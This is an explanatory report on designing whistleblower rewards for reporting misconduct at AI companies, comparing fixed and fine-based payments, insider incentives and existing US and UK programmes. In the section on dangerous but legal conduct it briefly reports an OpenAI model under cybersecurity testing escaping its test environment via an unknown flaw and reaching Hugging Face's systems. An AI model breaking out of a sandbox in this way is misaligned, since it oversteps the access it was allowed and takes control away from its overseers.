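# Whistleblower rewards for reporting AI misconduct: fixed or severity-based payments, and protection against false reports

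## What whistleblower rewards are and why they are proposed for AI companies

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Most are insiders: employees, contractors or former employees. They often report internally, to a manager, a compliance office or the board, before reporting externally, to an authority. The information they submit to an authority is called a tip. If the authority confirms the tip, it may impose a sanction on the violator, meaning a fine, forfeiture or other payment. A reward programme is an official scheme that pays people whose tips lead to a defined result, usually a sanction above a minimum size.

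Whistleblower reward programmes are found mainly in the United States. Lockhart (2024), in *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime*, counts four US programmes aimed specifically at economic crime, covering tax, securities, commodities and money laundering. The best known is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million. These payments rise with the severity of the violation to the extent that the fines do. A scheme could instead pay the same sum, set in advance, for every report that qualifies. Which design would suit AI companies better depends partly on the kind of misconduct the scheme has to catch.

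The most direct proposal for AI comes from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They propose a central office for the AI industry that would take in tips, investigate them and pay whistleblowers a share of the sanction, perhaps the same 10 to 30 per cent. Their main argument is that the office would make other rules more effective by raising the chance that breaches are discovered. The rules they have in mind are domestic AI regulation, the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, and possible international agreements that a country might sign and then secretly break. They also point to the more than $4 billion in penalties from the SEC programme between 2010 and 2023, though it is unclear from that figure how much the SEC would have recovered without paying whistleblowers.

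### How the issue arose at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". OpenAI's standard exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox read the agreement and reported that it lasted for life and that former employees would break it even by admitting it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

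Kokotajlo refused. He valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million and said he was prepared to forfeit all of it, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. He wrote on an online forum that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the Vox story, OpenAI stated that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. Kokotajlo's refusal had left him free to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

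The forum thread also contains an early, informal version of the reward idea. A user named simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work pay Kokotajlo part of what he had given up, both to reward him and to encourage employees who left later to refuse as well. Another participant thought the money might be better spent on a lawsuit against the clause, since a win would free every former employee at once. Legislators can likewise pay people who speak out, remove the penalty for speaking, or do both.

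On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the thirteen and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; six signed anonymously. The signers, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreements that bar criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits;
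- to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

None of the letter's four principles involves paying anyone. The letter is good evidence that insiders felt unable to speak, but weaker evidence that money would have persuaded them to, since Kokotajlo was ready to give up $1.7 million with no reward in return.

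### Why outsiders struggle to detect violations

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. A manager orders a second test with easier settings, and the published safety document covers only the second. People outside the company can use the released model, but they cannot see the first test or the messages in which staff discussed dropping it. They may not have access to the version the company tested, either. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents would need to know that the first test existed to ask about it. False safety statements are hard to detect for the same reason. If a company announces that a committee reviews every model before launch, only its own people can see the meetings and records that would show whether this is true.

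Hilton and colleagues complained in general terms that companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, with only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with the public. The one specific allegation made when the letter was published illustrates the problem. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the safety board the two companies shared. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Readers could not tell who was right. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the agreements the employees had signed may explain why they offered so little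 detail. But Kokotajlo was also passing on what others had told him, so even an insider's account may need checking by someone with the power to inspect company records.

In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblower cases from other industries, dated between 1978 and 2020, at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90 per cent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Where the misconduct was continuous and had a known end date, it had typically lasted about three years. The researchers drew their cases from published lists of famous whistleblowers, and people tend to reserve that word for insiders, so the sample cannot show what share of all violations insiders uncover. It does suggest that those who come forward usually know what is going on, and that probably holds for AI companies too, at least for staff who run the tests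 or write the safety documents.

Outside testers fall somewhere in between. AI companies invite these independent researchers to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour, so the testers see some things the public does not. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a company can cut off a tester's access by suspending an account, which gives the tester a reason to keep quiet about an inconvenient finding.

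### Three kinds of misconduct

"AI misconduct" covers at least three different things, and a reward programme has a different grip on each.

Some AI misconduct breaches laws that aren't specific to AI. A company that lies to investors about what its model can do, for example, commits securities fraud. Existing programmes pay for tips about such conduct. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, names two of them, the SEC's programme and a Justice Department pilot begun in 2024 that offers a portion of the resulting forfeiture. How much an insider can expect from either depends on how willing the authority is to bring cases. SEC awards fell steeply from earlier years to $60 million in fiscal 2025, and by March 2026 the SEC under its current leadership had charged only one AI-related fraud.

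Newer laws deal with AI itself. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 commentary on a federal bill, names three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European Union has its AI Act. Concealing a test result might breach one of these laws even if it misled no investor, provided the company had a duty to publish or report the result. A reward paid as a share of the penalty would then depend on the penalty's size. A 10 to 30 per cent share of a $1 million fine is $100,000 to $300,000. For the reward to match the equity Kokotajlo put at risk, the fine would have to be about $5.7 million at the 30 per cent rate or $17 million at 10 per cent. Some proposed laws include no fine to share. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make a company compensate a worker it had punished for speaking up, but AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments*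 (2026) notes that the bill contains no civil penalty beyond that. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, wants to add a penalty of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation.

Other conduct is dangerous but legal. Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had seen this coming could have given a valuable warning without being able to name a law that anyone was about to break. Most of what worried Kokotajlo was also legal. He thought OpenAI was moving too fast and spending too little on safety.

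If a whistleblower's reward is a share of the money an authority collects in fines, reporting dangerous but legal conduct earns nothing, however large the share, because there is no violation to fine. The same problem can arise with conduct that the law forbids. If a warning comes early enough for the company to fix the fault before it breaks the law, the authority again has nothing to collect, so the most useful warnings can go unrewarded.

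There seem to be two ways to reward reports of conduct that carries no fine. A legislature can make the conduct a breach of AI law, punishable by a fine. Or it can base the reward on something else, such as a fixed sum for each valid report or an official's assessment of the risk. The second option requires someone to decide which reports are valid without a rule to judge them by, and reasonable experts disagree widely about which AI risks are serious.

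### Three models of reward programme

Lockhart sorts the world's reward programmes into three types, which differ mainly in who controls the case.

In a *qui tam* action, a private person sues a wrongdoer on the state's behalf and keeps part of what the court awards. In the United States, the False Claims Act of 1863 allows such suits for fraud against the government. *New whistleblower rules encourage a nation of paid informants* (2026), an opinion article critical of such schemes, puts the whistleblower's share at 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. An AI company could fall under the Act if it used invented safety results to sell a model to a government agency. An insider could then sue without depending on a regulator's interest or technical skill. But the Act would not cover much of what people fear from AI companies, which would harm the public without defrauding the government.

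Cash for information is by far the most common model among countries that pay private-sector whistleblowers for reporting economic crime. The regulator receives the tip, decides alone whether to pursue it, and pays the whistleblower from the money recovered if the case succeeds. Such programmes usually require the whistleblower to come forward voluntarily with original information, meaning something from their own knowledge or analysis that the authority did not already have. The programmes set a minimum recovery and a range of percentages for the reward. The exact percentage depends on how much the tip helped, whether the whistleblower delayed, and whether they took part in the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker's AI office would follow this approach, which would need a regulator that can impose large fines and has staff able to judge whether a disputed test of an AI model was sound.

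Under the discretionary model, an authority may pay even if no successful prosecution follows. In principle, this is the only one of the three models that could reward a warning about a danger that breaks no law. But the insider cannot know in advance what reward a report will bring. Lockhart notes that a published range of percentages gives whistleblowers steady expectations, which helps them find lawyers. Discretion removes some of that predictability. A US scheme announced in October 2026 combines a set percentage with discretion. According to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026), President Trump promised successful whistleblowers 1 per cent of the fraud they report and said he would decide who gets paid.

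Britain's two main financial regulators strongly opposed rewards in 2014. They worried about the quality of tips, people entrapping one another for money, damage to internal reporting, and few whistleblowers ever being paid. Lockhart reviewed later evidence and found that rewards had increased insider reporting in the United States and Canada, but she described the research as young and heavily dependent on American data or on experiments. The research concerns financial crime, where the law is mature and money changes hands, so it applies best to fraud by AI companies and least to warnings about lawful risks.

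### Where things stand in December 2026

No reward programme specific to AI appears to be in force anywhere. This is most certain for US federal law and the European Union, and less certain for South Korea, China and the American states. In March 2026, Beri and Baker described an AI whistleblower office as something still to be designed, and the measures that have advanced since then mostly concern protection. The EU's rules against retaliation cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The main American bills, still pending in August 2026, would also protect AI insiders without paying them. The closest thing to an AI reward is a bill on chip smuggling, which would set aside 10 to 30 per cent of collected fines for awards and administration, according to the summary on Congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* page.

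New reward money is going to fields other than AI. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) describes a Justice Department programme that rewards tips about healthcare offences and fraud on government programmes, and pays part of the reward much earlier than usual. An engineer with proof that an AI company hid a safety test could use the programme only if the company had also defrauded a government programme.

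## How an insider weighs whether to report

An engineer who can prove that an AI company hid a safety test still has to decide whether to report it, even if a reward is on offer. A simple inequality describes the decision. The engineer reports when

p × R + M > q × L

For reporting to be worthwhile, the chance of an award (p) times its size (R), plus the moral value of reporting (M), has to exceed the chance of retaliation or a damaged career (q) times what the engineer would then lose (L). R, M and L are in dollars, and M is the most the engineer would give up to see the violation reported. Hardly anyone does this sum, and most of the numbers are hard to estimate, but writing it down makes it easier to see what a reward programme can change, and by how much.

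### What a programme can change

Legislators control R most directly, since they write the payment formula. The chance of an award depends more on the authority, which has to prove a violation and collect a fine. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. An insider with documents should have much better odds, because many tips are worthless. Still, the SEC team that sorts the tips has only 30 to 50 staff. The odds also worsen when an authority brings fewer cases, as Debevoise reports both the SEC and the Justice Department are doing.

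A programme can affect how much good a report would do, though it can't make someone care about biological weapons. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. An engineer who believes this has little hope of an award and little reason to think that a report would make anyone safer, so p and M are both low. More investigators with enough technical knowledge to judge a disclosure about AI would raise both p and M. Deadlines for responding to reports might too. Ganz and Koch point to EU rules that require the authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. AIWI has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and big technology companies, and reports do sometimes work. One insider's safety reports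 contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles.

Anonymity and laws against retaliation reduce the right-hand side. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) tested versions of both in a laboratory game. A manager could embezzle money at a third party's expense, and an employee who saw it could report it. The manager could then take up to 30 of the employee's 100 points. In some rounds the manager learned of the report only after making that choice, and in others the rules barred the manager from taking points from an employee who had reported. Such protection increased honest reporting.

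Insiders act on the risk they perceive, which may be greater than the real one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when a company could not enforce them.

The possible loss is unusually large at AI companies. Ganz and Koch put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. A dismissed engineer would give up about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone, and might not recover it in court. Many of the industry's workers in the United States are not citizens and may also lose their visas if they are dismissed, which makes it harder to stay and pursue a retaliation claim. Even an anonymous whistleblower may lose money, because their own shares may fall in value if the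 report leads to a large fine.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer on $557,000 a year sees a 60 per cent chance that reporting will cost two years' pay, and a 10 per cent chance of an award. The expected loss is 60 per cent of $1,114,000, or $668,400. Leaving moral motives aside, the engineer reports only if the expected award is larger than that, so the award itself must exceed about $6.7 million. A programme that paid 10 to 30 per cent of the fine would need a fine of about $67 million at the lowest rate, or $22 million at the highest.

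Only the salary input comes from data on AI companies. The 60 per cent is close to the rate of retaliation among the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, but Beri and Baker also count harassment that doesn't reduce pay. The two years and the 10 per cent are guesses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Award needed |
|---|---|
| No change | $6.7 million |
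| 50% chance of an award | $1.3 million |
| 1% chance of an award | $67 million |
| 25% chance of losing two years' pay | $2.8 million |
| Five years' pay at risk instead of two | $16.7 million |
| Only the equity part of two years' pay at risk | $2.9–3.8 million |
| Vested equity of $1.7 million also at risk | $16.9 million |
| Engineer values reporting at $300,000 | $3.7 million |

The chance of receiving an award strongly affects how large the award must be, because the insider's expected loss is divided by that chance. At 10 per cent, each extra $100,000 of expected loss adds $1 million to the award needed, and each $100,000 of moral value the insider places on reporting subtracts $1 million.

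Even $6.7 million is probably too low, because most people wouldn't value a 10 per cent chance of $6.7 million as highly as $668,400 in hand. Economists often model this kind of caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. For an engineer whose total wealth is $2 million, counting the pay at risk, that assumption raises the necessary award from $6.7 million to about $160 million. If the chance of an award is 50 per cent, the same engineer needs only about $2 million. The $160 million figure depends heavily on the model, but it suggests that a small chance of a large award is a poor way to persuade someone with a lot to lose. Delay weakens the incentive further, because the salary stops at once and the award may take years.

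An award also makes no difference to many insiders. In the original example, anyone who values reporting at more than $668,400 would report without one. A 10 per cent chance of $1 million is worth $100,000 on average, so it would sway only people who value reporting at between $568,400 and $668,400. Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, was well above that range. It is hard to say how many insiders fall within it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* mentions an anonymous survey from 2024 in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worried about their employers' approach to AI, but they gave up nothing by saying so, and their answers don't show how much they value reporting.

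### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

There is little research on whistleblowing at AI companies. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, cites Wu on what whistleblowers can contribute and on their weaker legal protection in private companies. Beri and Baker wanted data because Heyes and Kapur had shown theoretically that the best policy depends on why people report.

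They drew their 30 cases, all from 1970 onwards, at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and the other by Wikipedia. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Many of their results are ranges, in which the lower figure counts only the clear cases and the higher one adds those where the evidence was missing.

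At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and the researchers could not rule one out for any of the others. Ten also seemed to have a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Money may have been the only motive for one, Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Beri and Baker warn against concluding that money matters little, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

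Whistleblowers have reason to describe their motives as noble. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who had the same incentives but kept quiet, though some bias probably remains. They also cite a study of 26 people who reported drug companies under the False Claims Act. Those whistleblowers stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, yet they said their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them reported stress-related health problems, which the worked example leaves out.

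The main deterrents were fear of retaliation (43 to 83 per cent of cases), social pressure (47 to 77 per cent) and doubt that anyone would act on the tip (40 to 83 per cent). Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who had helped to run a hidden test could be in the same position. Concern about the effect on the organisation was a clear deterrent in only two cases.

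Their fears were often justified. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, including 27 to 37 per cent who were harassed, 20 to 30 per cent who lost their jobs unfairly and at least four people who received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, made little difference to 23 to 40 per cent and helped 17 to 30 per cent. The 60 per cent in the worked example is therefore high if it refers to dismissal. The award needed would be $2.2 million to $3.3 million using the dismissal rate, and $4.8 million to $6.3 million using the rate of career harm.

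Everyone in the sample reported, and their reports eventually succeeded. For them, the left-hand side of the inequality was larger, usually without an award. Most had strong moral motives, as expected, because people with weaker motives would have stayed silent. A reward might persuade those silent colleagues, but the sample includes none of them.

Fame may also distort the retaliation figures. Firings attract press coverage, while people who report anonymously and keep their jobs rarely become well known. On the other hand, whistleblowers whose tips failed may have suffered more than those who succeeded. Even if the 30 were a fair sample, a retaliation rate based on so few cases would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where a leaker may go to prison, so they are a poor guide to the risks at an AI company.

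Beri and Baker expect AI insiders to lose a lot by reporting, because careers in AI are lucrative and the field is small and full of gossip. They cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But if rival companies compete that hard for staff, a dismissed engineer may find another job quickly. According to AIWI, two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. They had made a general appeal after leaving, though, and a company might be warier of hiring someone who had given a regulator evidence against an employer.

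### Does money drive out moral motives?

Offering R may lower M, which we have so far treated as independent of it, because being paid for a good deed can make it feel less like one. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. Reporting falls if M drops by more than p × R. With a 10 per cent chance of an award, an offer of $1 million adds $100,000 to the left-hand side. If the offer also makes the engineer feel like a paid informer and lowers the moral value of reporting by $150,000, the engineer becomes less likely to report. At the same odds, an award of $6.7 million would add $670,000, far more than the loss. So crowding out should be most likely to reduce reporting when awards are small or unlikely.

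In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found some evidence of the effect using experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. The surveys compared rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and penalties for silence. In some cases rewards led to less reporting. When the violation was likely to arouse strong moral feelings, money was unnecessary or even harmful, and when it wasn't, the size of the reward was decisive. This is a problem for AI rewards, because a report that a model could help someone make a pathogen ought to arouse strong moral feelings. But the employees were imagining what they would do, and it is easy to turn down a reward when reporting won't cost you a $557,000 salary.

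Two other experiments found that money can discourage reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes one in which financial incentives had this effect in certain contexts. Wallmeier and Promann mention a field experiment by Fiorin (2023), in which education workers became less willing to report their colleagues' absences when reports earned money and had consequences for the absent colleague. Being paid to get a fellow worker into trouble probably feels worse than being paid to report a company's executives, so this result may apply only weakly to AI companies.

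*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) simulated firms with 471 participants at a Californian university. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team tasks meant to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which increased the firm's shared fund but cost six members of the public 2 units each. An employee who reported this paid 5 units ($2.50), and the manager lost 14. In half the treatments, the employee also received a reward of 10 units, for a net gain of 5. In some groups, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and in some they didn't know that the crime had cost them money.

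The reward significantly increased reporting, and Butler and colleagues found no substantial crowding out of the motives that came from expecting to be judged. Expecting to be judged encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public did not. The public may not see the harm from a hidden AI test, at least until something goes wrong, so an AI insider might prefer to stay out of the news. The finding on money offers limited reassurance, because the reward was certain and twice the cost of reporting, which would make crowding out hard to detect. An AI insider with a 10 per cent chance of an award would face very different conditions.

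Evidence from real cases also suggests that money increases reporting on balance. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of lawsuits against large US companies. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act could reward them, against 14 per cent elsewhere. Those sectors may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show the effect of money alone. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, provide a better test by studying appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentives under the Act. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases weren't mostly weak ones.

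Both studies are about financial fraud, where a successful case can bring in a lot of money, so they offer less support for small awards. They also don't cover warnings about lawful dangers, where conscience may be the main reason to speak. Iwasaki's *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* argues that a wish to help others is crucial to whether people report environmental violations, both internally and externally. If AI insiders are similar, the way officials present an award may matter as well as its size. Describing it as compensation for a damaged career might harm M less than calling it a bounty, though none of these experiments tested that.

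A legal duty to report serious AI risks might somewhat strengthen an insider's moral motive to report, without any payment. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple command to report all made people more likely to report misconduct. But nobody in the experiment risked a career by obeying, so a duty alone would be unlikely to persuade an engineer who expected to lose two years' pay.

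## Fixed payments

The simplest way for a legislature to pay the engineer is to set one sum, announced in advance, for every report that qualifies. Suppose an AI regulator offers $200,000 for proof that a company withheld safety test results it was legally required to disclose. The engineer sends in the results and the messages in which managers discussed leaving them out. Officials check that the engineer is eligible and that the information is new to them. They compare the documents with what the company filed, demand the company's records and decide whether the allegation is true. If it is, the engineer gets $200,000, whether the company later pays a $50 million fine or no fine.

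The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a valid report. The regulator could pay when it opens an investigation, when it confirms the facts, when prosecutors file charges or when a court convicts. Paying at the start of an investigation gets money to whistleblowers quickly, but it also rewards people whose suspicions turn out to be wrong. Waiting for a conviction avoids most of those mistaken payments, but whistleblowers may go years without a salary, and some accurate tips will earn nothing because prosecutors were busy or the company settled.

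The choice also affects how large the payment has to be. Suppose, using invented rates, that officials confirm half of all well-documented tips, prosecutors bring charges in half of the confirmed cases, and they win 80 per cent of those. An engineer with good documents then has a 50 per cent chance of payment if the scheme requires only confirmation, 25 per cent if it requires charges, and 20 per cent if it requires a conviction. To cover the expected loss of $668,400 in the earlier example, the regulator would have to offer about $1.3 million for a confirmed tip, $2.7 million for one that led to charges, or $3.3 million for one that led to a conviction. A large payment that requires a conviction can therefore be worth less to an insider than a smaller one that requires only confirmation.

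### Fixed payments and early payments

Whether a payment is fixed and when it is paid are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse. A regulator could promise $200,000 and pay it only after the last appeal. It could also promise 20 per cent of the fine and advance $200,000 of that when prosecutors file charges. Some benefits, such as quickly replacing a lost salary, depend on paying early, so a fixed sum that arrives five years later doesn't provide them.

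Fixed payments work well with early payment because officials can pay a fixed sum before they know how large the fine will be. At that stage, they could only estimate a reward set as a percentage of the fine.

### Advantages and drawbacks

With a fixed payment, an insider knows the sum before deciding whether to report, but still has to guess whether the report will qualify. Under a programme that pays 10 to 30 per cent of the fine, an insider who expects a fine of between $1 million and $100 million could receive anything from $100,000 to $30 million.

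A regulator can also pay a fixed sum when no fine follows, so it could reward an early warning that would earn nothing under a percentage scheme. It still needs a workable definition of what it pays for, such as "proof that a company withheld a required test". "Proof that a model is too dangerous" wouldn't work, because experts disagree so much about how dangerous models are.

Fixed payments also make budgeting easier. If the regulator expects 100 valid reports a year, it needs $20 million for awards at $200,000 each. But someone has to provide that money in advance, through taxes or a levy on AI companies. A scheme that pays whistleblowers a share of the fine can't run out of money in the same way, because the authority has already collected the money it pays out.

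The most obvious drawback of a fixed payment is that it is the same for trivial and grave violations. Someone who reports that a company filed its safety document a week late would receive $200,000, as would someone who reports that a company hid evidence that its model can help make a pathogen. Insiders would also have a reason to prefer the trivial case. A late filing is easy to prove, so the reporter might have a 90 per cent chance of payment, worth $180,000 on average. The pathogen case depends on disputed test results and hidden messages, so the chance might be only 20 per cent, worth $40,000 on average, and the company would probably fight it much harder. A regulator could end up with many reports about paperwork and few about the dangers that led the legislature to create the scheme.

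Senior staff often know the most and tend to have the most to lose, so a fixed payment would have to be large to interest them. An offer of $2 million might be enough, but the regulator would then also owe $2 million for each report of a late filing, or $100 million for 50 such reports. It could exclude minor breaches, though it would then have to judge severity, which fixed payments are meant to avoid.

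### The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program

The best current example of early payment is the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), which the US Justice Department introduced on 20 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026) gives a range of $10,000 to $30,000 for information leading to criminal charges, so the payment isn't quite fixed. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026), the written rules allow that much for each distinct tip. The department generally pays once the charges are public, without waiting for a conviction. Every award is discretionary, so someone whose tip leads to charges isn't guaranteed payment.

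According to the announcement, the early payment gives whistleblowers more certainty about amount and timing, which encourages them to come forward promptly. That seems right when the alternative is a percentage of an unknown forfeiture. But the largest award is three times the smallest, and whistleblowers still have to wait for the investigation to produce charges. An engineer whose employer stopped paying them on the day of the report would have no award until then.

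Tipsters can still receive a larger reward later if the case ends in large penalties or forfeiture. One possible route is the Department of Justice's older programme for reporting corporate crime, which the department says pays only if a tip leads to a successful forfeiture. When that programme began in 2024, a whistleblower could receive up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million forfeited and up to 5 per cent of further sums up to $500 million, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ launches new program to reward corporate whistleblowers*. Victims were paid first. On those terms, a $10 million forfeiture with no victims to repay could bring the whistleblower up to $3 million, a hundred times WHIP's maximum.

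WHIP covers two groups of offences, according to the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). The first is federal healthcare offences and related crimes. The second is fraud on programmes or benefits run by the Small Business Administration or the Departments of Agriculture, Education, Labor, War, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, or Health and Human Services.

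The department particularly wants tips about hospices, home healthcare, day care and special services. Tipsters must volunteer truthful, complete and original information in writing, cooperate fully and have taken no active part in the fraud.

Few AI insiders could use it. Even if a company had used invented safety results to sell a model to the Department of War, an employee would qualify only if prosecutors treated the sale as fraud on one of the department's programmes and brought criminal charges.

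According to *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program* (Superville, 2026), the White House gave the same maximum of $30,000 but said that a conviction or a significant enforcement action was required. President Trump's promise of 1 per cent of the fraud also conflicts with the rules. EconoTimes found no such formula in them, and they leave decisions about awards to the Justice Department. For a $100 million fraud, 1 per cent would be $1 million, compared with at most $30,000 under the rules. A fixed payment is meant to let reporters know the sum in advance, but they can't if the president and the department announce different sums.

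The Treasury has committed $25 million to the three-year pilot but hasn't specified how much of it is for awards. The full amount would pay for 833 awards at the top rate or 2,500 at the bottom. *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch* (Bacall, 2026) reports that Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald, who runs the Justice Department's fraud division, said thousands of tips had arrived within days. The money, or at least the publicity around it, does seem to attract tips, but it is much too early to know how many will lead to charges.

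A $30,000 payment is more than ten months' pay for a care worker earning $35,000 a year, but less than three weeks' pay for the AI engineer on $557,000. Even if the engineer were certain to receive it, the payment would offset only a 2.7 per cent chance of losing two years' salary. An AI programme could copy WHIP's timing, but it would need to pay much larger sums.

### Edward Baker's criticism

In *The Joker's Wild*, an article for the Justice Connection newsletter, Edward Baker (2026) accepts that quick payment may appeal to people who can't wait years for a case to end. He agrees that delay in other US programmes is a real problem for whistleblowers, who often risk their reputations and sometimes their finances. But he thinks potential whistleblowers and their lawyers should be wary of WHIP, which he expects to be less effective and less transparent than existing programmes.

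He first argues that WHIP mostly duplicates them. The Justice Department's corporate programme already rewards tips about healthcare fraud. It covers only corporate crime and pays only when the forfeiture exceeds $1 million, but Baker doubts that these limits matter much if prosecutors concentrate on the largest frauds, as he thinks they should. WHIP also overlaps with the False Claims Act, under which the government has recovered more than $85 billion since 1986. Lawyers handling a civil case under the Act can pass a whistleblower's information to criminal prosecutors.

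This argument is more convincing for large frauds than for small ones. Someone who reports a day-care owner for stealing $300,000 in public money couldn't use the corporate programme, because the forfeiture would be too small. A False Claims Act suit might pay the reporter 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovered, or $45,000 to $90,000 if it recovered everything, but the reporter would have to bring the suit and wait for the result. WHIP pays less, but sooner and with less trouble. For a large corporate fraud, Baker seems to be right that WHIP mainly adds early payment.

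Nobody seems to have replied directly to Baker, but McDonald had defended the programme a month earlier. McDonald said that tipsters could now be paid when there was an arrest, while every earlier programme had made them wait until the end of the case. Since Baker accepts that early payment has some appeal, they disagree mainly about whether it justifies a separate programme. The department could instead have added an early payment to the corporate programme. A legislature designing rewards for reporting AI misconduct would have the same option, and one office that made both payments would probably confuse insiders less than two programmes with different rules.

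### Capped rewards for cartel informants

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers up to £250,000 for inside information about cartels, which are secret agreements between businesses to fix prices, share out markets or rig bids. The CMA's *Blowing the whistle on cartels* announced the increase from £100,000, and the higher reward was still on offer in August 2026.

Under the CMA's *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014), the reward varies up to a cap, depending on what the authority achieved with the information, how much economic harm the information helped to stop or expose, how much effort the informant made, and how much risk the informant took. Officials pay only when the investigation ends, because they can't judge the value of the information before then, but they reimburse expenses along the way. They may give an informant a rough, non-binding range early on.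 They can also turn information down without giving reasons, or accept it and then drop the case in favour of more urgent work, in which case the informant gets no reward.

An informant therefore knows the most they could receive but not what they will receive, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed payment. Paying informants for the risks they take might still suit AI, because a regulator could give more to an engineer who stood to lose a visa and unvested shares than to someone who had already retired. The CMA also prefers informants to get in touch before they have gathered all their evidence, so that officials can explain what would be useful and what would be dangerous to collect. That advice could help an AI insider who is thinking of copying confidential files.

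The cap limits rewards even in modest cases. The CMA fined two makers of furniture parts £2.8 million after an informant's tip. A 10 to 30 per cent share of that would be £280,000 to £840,000, so even the lowest share exceeds the current cap. The cap is also less than a year's pay for the engineer on $557,000.

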